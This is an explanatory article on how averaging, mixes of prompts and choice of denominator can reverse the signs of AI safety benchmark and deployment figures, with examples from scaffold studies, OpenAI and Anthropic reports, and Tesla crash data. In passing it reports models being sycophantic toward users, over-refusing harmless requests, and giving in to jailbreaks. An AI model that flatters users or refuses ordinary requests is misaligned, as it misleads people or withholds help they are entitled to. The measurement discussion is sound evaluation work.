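Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed the 60,112 that remained after exclusions. One of the four benchmarks measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using 500 opinion questions from imaginary users who reveal their own views. The percentages below are the shares of answers that did not simply side with the user, so higher is better.

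| Model | Without a scaffold | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The last row averages the change in sycophancy under map-reduce across models, and its sign depends on which models Gringras chose. Without Opus, the average would be +4.8 points, and without Llama it would be −4.1. A reader who saw only that row would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

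Unlike Kadadekar's splits, these opposite signs are not due to noise. The changes for Opus and Llama are each more than five times their standard error, while the other three are within about one and a half standard errors. Map-reduce also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 16, with the best model falling and the worst rising. A scaffold that pulls every model towards the same middle level helps models that start below that level and harms those that start above it, so an average over models will mostly reflect how many started above it.

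Gringras also grouped the same responses by whether the smaller questions from map-reduce mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions.

| Smaller questions | Cases | Became less sycophantic | Became more sycophantic | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the user's views | 1,528 | 241 | 176 | +4.3 |
| Mention of the user's views | 945 | 95 | 154 | −6.2 |
| All | 2,473 | 336 | 330 | +0.2 |

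The two signs are real features of the data, but the grouping can't show what caused them. Gringras warns against concluding that repeating the user's views makes the model give in to them, because the groups depend on what map-reduce produced. Perhaps models repeated the user's politics on the questions where politics mattered most and the pressure to agree was strongest.

### Which tests go into the average

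The other three benchmarks were BBQ, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Each scaffold raised some scores and lowered others, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
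| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold have the same overall effect, and each is negative only because of one benchmark. Weighted by the number of responses, ReAct's effect would be about +0.2 points without XSTest/OR-Bench, and the multi-agent scaffold's would be about +2.3 without BBQ. Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat any effect within 2 points of zero as practically equivalent to no effect, and both overall effects fall within that range. For the multi-agent scaffold, this classification is misleading because the overall effect combines a substantial loss on one benchmark with gains on two others.

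The overall loss on BBQ also combines a gain on one type of question with a larger loss on another. With the critic, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, while accuracy on questions with the fact added fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A test with only ambiguous questions would therefore have shown an improvement. This pattern is the reverse of what gender training did to answers about physical appearance. The critic's instructions were to look for bias, which may have led the model to avoid naming anyone, even when the text gave the answer. In a further experiment, Gringras varied only how forcefully the instructions asked for a review of bias. On questions with a clear answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% with no such review to 31.6% with the most forceful one.

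In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Every number in their test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the June version called almost every number composite. A model that does this scores close to 0% when all the numbers are prime, 50% on an even mix and 100% when none are prime. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and accuracy then fell only from 84% to 51%. On composite numbers alone, the June version would probably have scored higher than the March version.

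The mix of requests can also change the sign of a result on a refusal test. XSTest/OR-Bench, as Gringras used it, contains 375 harmless requests and 125 harmful ones, so three quarters of the score depends on answering harmless requests. Map-reduce made some models refuse less. GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. If a change cut refusals of harmless requests by 10 percentage points and refusals of harmful ones by 20, the score would rise by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 points. If half the requests were harmful, the same change would lower the score by 5 points.

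Missing data can also shift the mix. The table below compares Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro without a scaffold. Gringras published the averages in the last row, Opus's sycophancy score, and Gemini's score in the first row. The other three figures are approximations calculated from the published rates.

| | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ and TruthfulQA together | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | 88% | 76% |
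| Sycophancy | 49.0% | no valid data |
| Average of everything available | 85.2% | 89.6% |

Opus leads Gemini in both rows where the two can be compared, but Gemini has the higher average. The hard sycophancy questions make up 19% of Opus's average and none of Gemini's. This is the same mechanism as in the constructed two-model table, but in a real safety evaluation. It is not quite Simpson's paradox because Gemini has no sycophancy score to compare.

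The gap arose because the 2,000 sycophancy responses recorded for Gemini 3 Pro came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras rightly removed them. Including them would have made Gemini's average about 73%. Gringras states that Gemini's average covers only three benchmarks, but someone who ranked the models by their listed averages would put the wrong one first.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single score, averaged over all four benchmarks, would distinguish the models. The reliability coefficient runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier summary of the work, gave a coefficient of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that no combined safety score was reliable and that rankings "reverse completely" from one benchmark to another. After corrections to the data, the coefficient is 0.251,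 with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

Both intervals range from useless to rather good, so the earlier conclusion was too strong. The revised paper says only that an interval this wide can't justify using one combined score to decide whether to release a model, which is a fair reading. Six models and four benchmarks are probably too few to settle the question.

The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This doesn't show that model rankings reverse, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. If every model scored 40 points lower on sycophancy than on BBQ, the benchmark would explain a lot of variation, but the models would stay in the same order. Evidence for reversals has to come from models responding differently to the same change, as Opus and Llama do under map-reduce.

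### How the answers are scored

In late 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same model the same mathematics test and got different results. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the institutes traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and how long a reply it allowed. When the true effect is small, such details can determine whether the measured effect is positive or negative.

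For example, some replies to multiple-choice questions contain no answer that the scoring program can recognize. Gringras counted these as unsafe and then repeated the analysis without them. For Gemini with ReAct, the sign changed:

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Without a scaffold | ReAct | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as unsafe | 93.5% | 91.8% | −1.6 |
| Left out | 94.4% | 95.0% | +0.6 |

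(The first change is −1.6 because Gringras calculated it before rounding the rates.) ReAct raised the share of unreadable replies from 1.0% to 3.4%. Many of them may have been cut off, because a configuration error limited models inside a scaffold to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048, and Gemini's replies to BBQ under ReAct often came close to that limit. If so, the minus sign reflects a test setting rather than Gemini's judgement. Gemini with ReAct was the only one of the 18 combinations of model and scaffold in which the treatment of unreadable replies reversed the sign.

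The method of detecting refusals matters more. In an early version of the study, Gringras searched replies for typical refusal phrases, a common shortcut, before switching to an AI judge. The two methods agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The phrase search tended to misclassify long explanations as partial compliance.

Gringras says the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Only one has opposite signs under the two methods. On a measure that Gringras calls boundary softening, DeepSeek changed by −14.2 points according to the phrase search and by +3.6 according to the judge. Another finding that Gringras lists as reversed went from −28.6 points to zero, so it disappeared rather than changing sign. The gap between methods could be even larger in Kadadekar's data, where the refusal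 rate for one compressed version of mistral-7b differed by 65 points between a phrase search and an AI judge.

An AI judge can also bias the results. Gringras checked the judge used for refusals by having Opus 4.6 label a sample of the same replies, and the two agreed on about 95% of them. That is reassuring for large effects, but a judge could still create an effect of a point or two by treating replies from one scaffold slightly more leniently.

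The form of the question can also change a score. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and included MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for comparison. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones.

| Benchmark | With a list of answers | Without a list | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
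| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Because the scoring method changed along with the form, the differences can't show that models behave more safely without a list. The differences are also less certain than they appear, since the one for BBQ was 16.2 points in the earlier summary, over three times the later figure.

On sycophancy, changing the form of the questions also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% with a list of answers, and Opus led GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0% without one. Gringras presents this as evidence that the form of a test can reorder models, but only 70 of the questions were about sycophancy, and a 15-point gap on 70 questions is less than two standard errors. In the main study, which used 500 sycophancy questions with a list of answers, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%. The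 change of leader may therefore be due more to which 70 questions Gringras drew than to their form.

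## Can deployment figures point one way by the day and another by the month?

Deployment figures, which describe how a product behaves with real users, can in principle point one way by the day and another by the month. A common one is the share of users who had at least one incident, such as a harmful reply, during some period. For a fixed set of users, that share cannot fall as the period gets longer. How fast it grows depends on whether incidents keep happening to the same people, so one product can have a lower daily share than another but a higher monthly share.

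### Repeat incidents and new ones

Suppose products A and B each have 10,000 users. The same 100 users of A have an incident every day. Each user of B has an independent 0.2% chance of an incident each day.

| Period | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 days | 1% | 0.996% |
| 6 days | 1% | 1.19% |
| 7 days | 1% | 1.39% |
| 30 days | 1% | 5.83% |

A user of B gets through one day without an incident with probability 0.998, and through n days with probability 0.998^n. If p is the daily chance, the share of users with at least one incident in n days is therefore

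1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 1% gives n = ln 0.99 / ln 0.998, or about 5.02. A looks worse over periods of up to five days, and B looks worse from six days on.

The two products swap places only because the monthly share counts each person once, however many incidents that person had. A has 100 incidents a day and B has about 20, so after 30 days A has had 3,000 incidents among 100 people, and B about 600 among 583 people. A therefore has more incidents than B over both the day and the month. The average of the 30 daily shares is also higher for A, at 1% compared with 0.2% for B.

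Most real products probably fall somewhere between A and B, with incidents more likely for some users than for others. In a hypothetical product C, a tenth of users have a 5% chance of an incident each day and the rest have none. The share of users with an incident is 0.5% over one day and 7.9% over 30 days, and it can never exceed 10%. C looks worse than B over periods of up to 47 days, and B looks worse over longer ones. When the concentration is less extreme, this reversal can come well after a month.

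The same formula applies when a tester tries each harmful prompt k times and counts the prompt as a failure if any attempt gets harmful help. After one attempt per prompt, a model that always gives in on 1% of prompts looks worse than a model with a 0.2% chance of giving in on each attempt at any prompt. After ten attempts, the second model looks worse, with failures on 1.98% of prompts compared with 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends "all-of-k" reporting, which gives the share of prompts on which a model holds firm every time, or one minus the share with any failure. It also lists dependence between failures as a problem with field records, which is a reason to check that real users' incidents are independent before applying the formula to them.

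Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that a bug can affect a much larger share of users than of requests. From 5 August 2025, a bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the replies worse. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

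If a constant 0.8% of requests had failed, independently of one another, a user would have needed about 45 requests to have a 30% chance of meeting the bug. The errors weren't independent, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. This clustering lowers the share of users affected by a given number of bad requests, while the surge at the end of August raised the share affected. The bug affected quality rather than safety, but a developer could easily report a safety fault by share of requests or by share of users.

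No published deployment metric seems to reverse when only the window length changes. Showing a reversal would require figures for both sides of a comparison over two window lengths, and the published cases below don't provide them.

### Users, conversations and messages

A developer can also divide by users, conversations or messages. In the following hypothetical example, a product's 1,000 users start having fewer but longer conversations. Each column covers one week.

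| Share with an incident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) |
| Conversations | 50 of 5,000 (1%) | 50 of 4,000 (1.25%) |
| Messages | 100 of 50,000 (0.2%) | 150 of 100,000 (0.15%) |

The product looks safer by users and by messages but less safe by conversations, even though the window is the same throughout.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave two denominators for each of three concerns:

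| Concern | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user shares cover one week. OpenAI does not state a window for the message shares or report a share of conversations. Dividing one suicide figure by the other would also be meaningless, because the user figure counts only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

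For psychosis and mania, the ratio between the two shares indicates how concentrated flagged messages are among users. If both shares cover the same week, the number of flagged messages per flagged user is about one seventh of the average number of messages per user. If users averaged 70 messages a week, each flagged user would average about ten flagged messages. Because the published shares are rounded to so few digits, the true number could be anywhere from about five to 16.

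A weekly share can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people are counted again. Suppose every user stayed active all year and 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning each week. The yearly share would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, but about 7.5% if each week were an independent draw. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplies 0.15% by 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. This keeps the weekly window but assumes that all 900 million use ChatGPT every week and that the rate hasn't changed since the previous autumn. Multiplying the result by 52 to get a yearly total would count many people more than once.

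Lengthening the window also changes who counts as an active user. Suppose 1,000 people use a product every day, and 10% of them are emotionally dependent on it. A different 1,000 people try it each day and never come back, and 1% of them are dependent. On any one day, 110 of the 2,000 active users are dependent, or 5.5%. Over 30 days it is 400 of 31,000, or 1.3%, because the month includes 30,000 one-time users but still only 1,000 daily users. A rival product with 2% over both windows would look better by the day and worse by the month. Here the share falls as the window lengthens, whereas product B's share rose.

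A share of users is hard to interpret without the period it covers. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that less than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours without a break, but it doesn't give the period. If 2% did so each day, independently of the day before, about 45% would do so at least once in 30 days.

False alarms affect user shares more than message shares. OpenAI notes that catching a useful number of rare cases means tolerating some false positives. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a developer counts every user with a flagged message. The errors add 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages. But someone who sends 100 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, which is two thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reports for suicide. OpenAI may well identify users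 more carefully, but any method that counts a user after a single flag will collect more mistaken flags as the window lengthens.

Counting single messages can also miss real cases that someone reading the whole conversation might catch. In a later account of its safety work, OpenAI says that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* points out that developers rarely record exposure, meaning how much people used a system, so incident counts often can't be converted into rates. If incidents double while messages triple, the count rises but the rate per message falls by a third.

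Exposure data are lacking, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, divides OpenAI's content moderation actions by an estimate of daily ChatGPT messages. Its wider index of incidents per unit of use falls, which it describes as consistent with improving safety. But the index covers only 2023 to 2025, and the message data begin in 2024, so there are only two annual points for OpenAI. Moderation actions are also a poor measure of incidents, because a company that moderates less will appear safer.

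### A changing mix of users

A monthly incident rate can change even if the product behaves exactly as before with every kind of user. For example, if incidents occur in 0.5% of conversations about programming and 8% of conversations about relationships, doubling the share about relationships from one month to the next can raise the overall rate.

| | Share about relationships | Overall incident rate |
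|---|---|---|
| First month | 5% | 0.875% |
| Second month, same behaviour | 10% | 1.25% |
| Second month, both rates a fifth lower | 10% | 1% |

The increase in the second row is the change in the share times the gap between the two rates, or 0.05 × 7.5 = 0.375 percentage points. Both rates would have to fall by 30% to keep the overall rate level. Any smaller improvement would appear in the monthly figures as a deterioration.

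The rates in this example resemble real ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A language model rated each conversation's "disempowerment potential" from none to severe, based on whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. The rating was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

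The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs, in which the chatbot might mislead someone, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania isn't comparable, because it is the share of weekly users who show symptoms. If each Claude user had ten conversations a week and no user had more than one severe case, about 0.76% of users would have one each week.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The sample has 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 for each month except the last, which was incomplete. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

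They considered several explanations:

- Users brought up different subjects. High-risk subjects did become more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of subject can't explain the whole trend.
- Users became more vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues think a steady rise in the whole population unlikely, but they can't exclude it.
- Users became more willing to tell Claude about their problems.
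- Different people began to leave ratings. As models improved, fewer users may have complained about simple failures, so emotional conversations would make up more of the sample.
- New models behaved differently. The rise coincided roughly with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months instead of jumping at the release.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that several of these causes probably contributed to the rise and that they can't attribute it to any one of them. Their check within subjects is the right way to test for a change of mix, but it tests only the mix of subjects. The people who talk to Claude about their relationships, for example, could have changed a great deal while the subject stayed the same. The sample of ratings certainly changed, since the share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later.

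Their data also contain mixed signs. For each of 20 subjects, they correlated its monthly share of the sample with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was positive for 15 subjects and negative for five:

| Subject | Correlation across months |
|---|---|
| Mental health and psychology | +0.92 |
| Personal relationships and social life | +0.83 |
| Science, AI and technology | +0.18 |
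| Software development | −0.92 |
| Marketing and communications | −0.94 |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the positive correlations could mean that users like such conversations, though they acknowledge other explanations. The signs may just reflect separate trends in popularity and disempowerment potential. If disempowerment potential rose in most subjects over the year, a subject that was becoming more popular would have a positive correlation, and one that was losing popularity, as software development was, would have a negative one, even if neither trend affected the other. Correlating month-to-month changes would remove most of the shared trend and might change the signs.

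### Tesla's crash rates

Driving data go back further than chatbot data, and they include a case where the mix can be estimated. From 2018, the carmaker Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. It also published a rate for cars driven without Autopilot but with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

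*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports for July 2018 to March 2021. On average, cars on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways. In a study of Tesla cars in everyday use, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of miles without Autopilot. In a large national study of drivers, the crash rate per mile was 2.01 times as high on other roads as on freeways.

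Goodall used these figures to estimate what each crash rate would be if 28% of the miles were on freeways, as in the national study. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its crash rate on freeways, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

so f is about 22.3, and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. Weighting those two rates by 28% and 72% gives 38.6. The adjustment raises Autopilot's rate by about 62% and the other rate by only about 1%, because driving without Autopilot already had nearly the national mix of roads.

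| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot, reported | Without Autopilot, reported | Autopilot, adjusted | Without Autopilot, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 quarters | 27.6 | 48.7 | 44.6 | 49.4 |
| April to June 2019 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| October to December 2019 | 32.6 | 47.6 | 52.6 | 48.3 |

The adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. In two of the 11 quarters, it reversed the advantage, leaving Autopilot with the higher crash rate. Tesla didn't publish the numbers of crashes or miles, so nobody outside the company can tell whether those two reversals were due to chance.

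Whether Autopilot has an advantage on average depends on Goodall's estimate of how much more dangerous other roads are than freeways. With his method, the advantage would disappear if crashes were 2.33 times as frequent on other roads, only slightly above his figure of 2.01. His ratio covers severe and police-reportable crashes. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, and in the national study, airbag crashes were slightly more frequent on freeways (29 per 100 million miles, against 26 on other roads). Using the ratio for airbag crashes would increase Autopilot's advantage to about 47%. But that ratio is based on only about nine crashes, so Goodall had good reason to prefer the broader category. The 10% advantage is best read as a rough estimate, and the true difference could be a disadvantage.

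Adjusting for drivers' ages raised both of Tesla's crash rates by about 11%, because Tesla owners are concentrated in age groups that crash less often. The adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but it can't change which of Tesla's two rates is higher, because Goodall had only one survey of owners' ages and applied it to both. If owners who use Autopilot differ in age from those who don't, each rate would need its own adjustment.

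*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) reports that Tesla revised its past reports in January 2023 and replaced its two non-Autopilot categories (with and without active safety features) with a single one. Tesla also corrected some errors, which changed Autopilot's quarterly rates by −10.8% to +12.7%. Over the same 11 quarters, the average rate without Autopilot is 71.3 in the revised figures, so Autopilot's advantage, before any adjustment for roads, grows from 43% to 62%.

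If Tesla had only combined the two categories, each new rate would lie between the two old ones. Goodall found that the new rate was higher than both in most quarters, so Tesla must also have moved or removed some crashes or miles. The new rate also stays close to the old rate for driving without safety features, although those features are normally on. Goodall considered several explanations but couldn't confirm any of them.

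Publishing rates by road type avoids much of this guesswork. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-car company Waymo, calculated separate benchmark crash rates for freeways and surface streets in several American cities. A company can use these rates to compare its cars with human drivers on the same kind of road.

### When a model changes in mid-period

Goodall also points out that the quarterly Tesla reports cover a changing fleet running different software versions, so the quarterly rates are not repeated measurements of one system. Chatbots change in the same way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. An average over that October would combine two days of the old model with 29 of the new one.

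If a developer replaces a model halfway through a month, the monthly average may describe neither version. Suppose users have a 0.4% chance of an incident on each of the first 15 days and a 0.1% chance on each of the next 15. The average daily rate is 0.25%, which is neither model's rate. Over the month, 7.2% of users have at least one incident, compared with 3.0% if the new model had been running throughout. Most of that 7.2% had an incident with the old model.

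Regularly replacing a model can also make the daily and monthly trends point in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a safer model on the first day of each 30-day month. Users then find ways around its safeguards, and the model's rate of harmful replies rises by 0.02 percentage points a day.

| Month | First day | Last day | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.58% | 2.29% |
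| 2 | 1.70% | 2.28% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1.40% | 1.98% | 1.69% |

The rate rises daily throughout each model's deployment, but the monthly average falls by 0.3 points each month. Someone who saw only the monthly figures would miss that every model was getting less safe after release.

Several models can answer within one conversation. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could temporarily switch individual messages to a different model when a conversation became sensitive. A rate per conversation or per user would then combine the behaviour of two or more models. A rate per model could also mislead, because the model chosen for its greater care would receive the most difficult messages and could look worse overall, for the same reason as the new model in the two-model table.

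## When the signs differ, which one answers the question?

In the two-model table, the new model does better on each type of prompt and worse overall. Which comparison matters depends on why the new model received so many adversarial prompts, which the counts don't show. If the tester chose the prompts, the comparison within types is the right one. If the new model attracted them, each comparison is right for a different question.

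### If the tester chose the prompts

Suppose the tester sent the new model mostly adversarial prompts and the old model mostly ordinary ones. The type of prompt is then a confounder, because it affects both which model answers and whether the reply breaks the rules. The 13.3-point gap between the totals reflects both the tester's choice of prompts and the difference between the models.

One can remove the tester's decision by comparing the models within each type of prompt or by standardizing, which means recomputing both totals with the same mix of prompts. If each type makes up half the prompts, the old model's total is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, and the new model's is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

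| Mix applied to both models | Old model | New model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% adversarial | 4.8% | 2.9% | −1.9 |
| 50% adversarial | 16% | 10.5% | −5.5 |
| 90% adversarial | 27.2% | 18.1% | −9.1 |

The size of the gap depends on the mix, but the new model wins under any mix applied to both.

Standardizing corrects only for the factors the tester used to sort the prompts. If the tester also saved the cleverest jailbreaks for the new model, that model's 20% comes from harder prompts than the old model's 30%, and the true gap is wider than the table shows.

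### Patients and plants

Lindley and Novick (1981) showed in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* that the same numbers can justify opposite decisions. They presented the numbers first as a medical study of 80 patients, then as a farming trial of 80 plants.

| | Men, or tall plants | Women, or short plants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, or white variety | 18 of 30 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
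| No treatment, or black variety | 7 of 10 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

In the medical study the percentages are recovery rates. Treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among both men and women. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women, who recovered less often with or without it. They conclude that a new patient should not have the treatment, even if the patient's sex is unknown. Otherwise a doctor would refuse it to any man and any woman, but give it to a patient whose sex was unknown.

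In the farming trial, the percentages are the shares of plants with a high yield. A farmer should plant the white variety, even though it does worse among tall plants and among short ones, because the variety affects how tall the plants grow and the farmer can't choose their height separately.

Lindley and Novick explained the difference through exchangeability, a judgement that a new case is similar enough to the recorded ones for their frequencies to apply to it. They judged that the recovery rates for each sex apply to a new patient, who has about a one-half chance of being male whatever the treatment. The patient's chance of recovery is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with the treatment and 50% without it, the same calculation as standardizing. But a new white plant is as likely to be tall as the white plants in the trial were, so the overall 50% applies.

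They chose not to discuss causes because they thought the concept lacked a clear definition. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) argues that the answer depends on causes, and reports that Lindley later regretted the choice. Sex is a confounder because it influenced who got the treatment. Height is a mediator, which means that the change under study influences it and it in turn influences the outcome.

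Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A back-door path connects the treatment to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, so any association along it is not an effect of the treatment. Grouping by a factor gives the right answer if the factor blocks every such path and is not an effect of the treatment. Sometimes neither the combined nor the separate figures are right, because a path runs through something nobody measured, such as the quality of the jailbreaks.

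Sprenger and Weinberger stress that an analyst cannot distinguish a confounder from a mediator using statistics alone. The causal diagrams for the two cases are compatible with the same data, so the analyst also needs outside knowledge, such as who assigned the prompts.

Pearl also proved a causal version of the rule that a reversal requires different mixes. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it must make that outcome more likely overall, unless it changes the subgroups' shares. So when a model really is safer on every type of prompt but its overall result gets worse after release, an evaluator still has to determine whether the release changed the mix of prompts.

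Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose objections Sprenger and Weinberger discuss, reject Pearl's explanation of why people find reversals paradoxical. They point out that a reversal is just as surprising when someone pours coloured marbles from two bags into one box, where causes play no part. In their survey, only 12% of students recognized that subgroup rates do not settle the order of the overall rates. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the two sets of figures, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for that.

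### If the new model attracts the prompts

Suppose that nobody assigned the prompts, and that the new model's abilities attracted people who wanted to misuse it. The type of prompt is then a mediator, as height was for the plants. Part of the new model's effect comes from changing the mix of prompts, and standardizing would remove that part. The totals of 4.8% and 18.1% measure the harm per prompt after release.

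This holds only if the adversarial share would have stayed at 10% without the release. If a new jailbreaking tool would have raised it to 30% anyway, the old model would have broken the rules on 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4% of prompts. The release would then account for 7.7 of the 13.3 percentage points.

von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, give formulas for separating the part of an effect that runs through a mediator. They used them on the figures for Italy and China, treating the age of patients as the mediator between a country and its death rate among known cases. The same formulas apply to the two models:

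| Effect | Comparison | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | New model with its own mix, against old model with its own mix | 18.1 − 4.8 = +13.3 |
| Direct | New model with the old mix, against old model with the old mix | 2.9 − 4.8 = −1.9 |
| Indirect | Old model with the new mix, against old model with the old mix | 27.2 − 4.8 = +22.4 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 20.5, not 13.3, because the extra adversarial prompts do less harm with the new model than they would have with the old one. The formulas also assume that no hidden factor influences more than one of the three variables. If publicity about a jailbreak both drew attackers to the new model and made each attack more effective, the split between direct and indirect effects would be wrong.

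Different people need different rows and columns of these tables:

| Who is asking | Question | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer choosing a training recipe | Which model breaks the rules less often on the same prompts? | 16% | 10.5% |
| A user with an ordinary request | Which model is safer for this request? | 2% | 1% |
| A regulator counting total harm | How many replies broke the rules? | 48 | 181 |

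The developer's row uses equal shares, but any fixed mix gives the same winner. A developer that has already chosen a recipe and is deciding whether to release the model has the same question as the regulator.

If the new model received 2,000 prompts with the same mix, the regulator's count would double to 362, but the rate would still be 18.1%.

A regulator also has to look beyond one company. Suppose the 800 extra adversarial prompts came from a rival product that behaves like the old model, and the 800 missing ordinary prompts moved to that rival.

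| Replies that broke the rules | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| This company's model | 48 | 181 |
| Rival's model | 240 | 16 |
| Both | 288 | 197 |

The company's rate nearly quadruples, but total harm falls by almost a third because the attackers have moved to a model that resists attacks better. If the release had encouraged new attackers instead, total harm would have risen.

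### When grouping creates a false relation

Grouping the data as finely as possible isn't always safest, because grouping can make unrelated things look related. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011) sets out the causes behind Edward Simpson's original examples, one of which involves a pack of cards that a baby has played with. In the full pack, red and black cards are equally likely to be court cards (kings, queens and jacks). Among the dirty cards, and among the clean ones, colour and court cards are related, because the baby preferred certain cards and got those dirty. The combined figures give the right answer here, but in Simpson's example of treatment and sex, the figures for each sex do.

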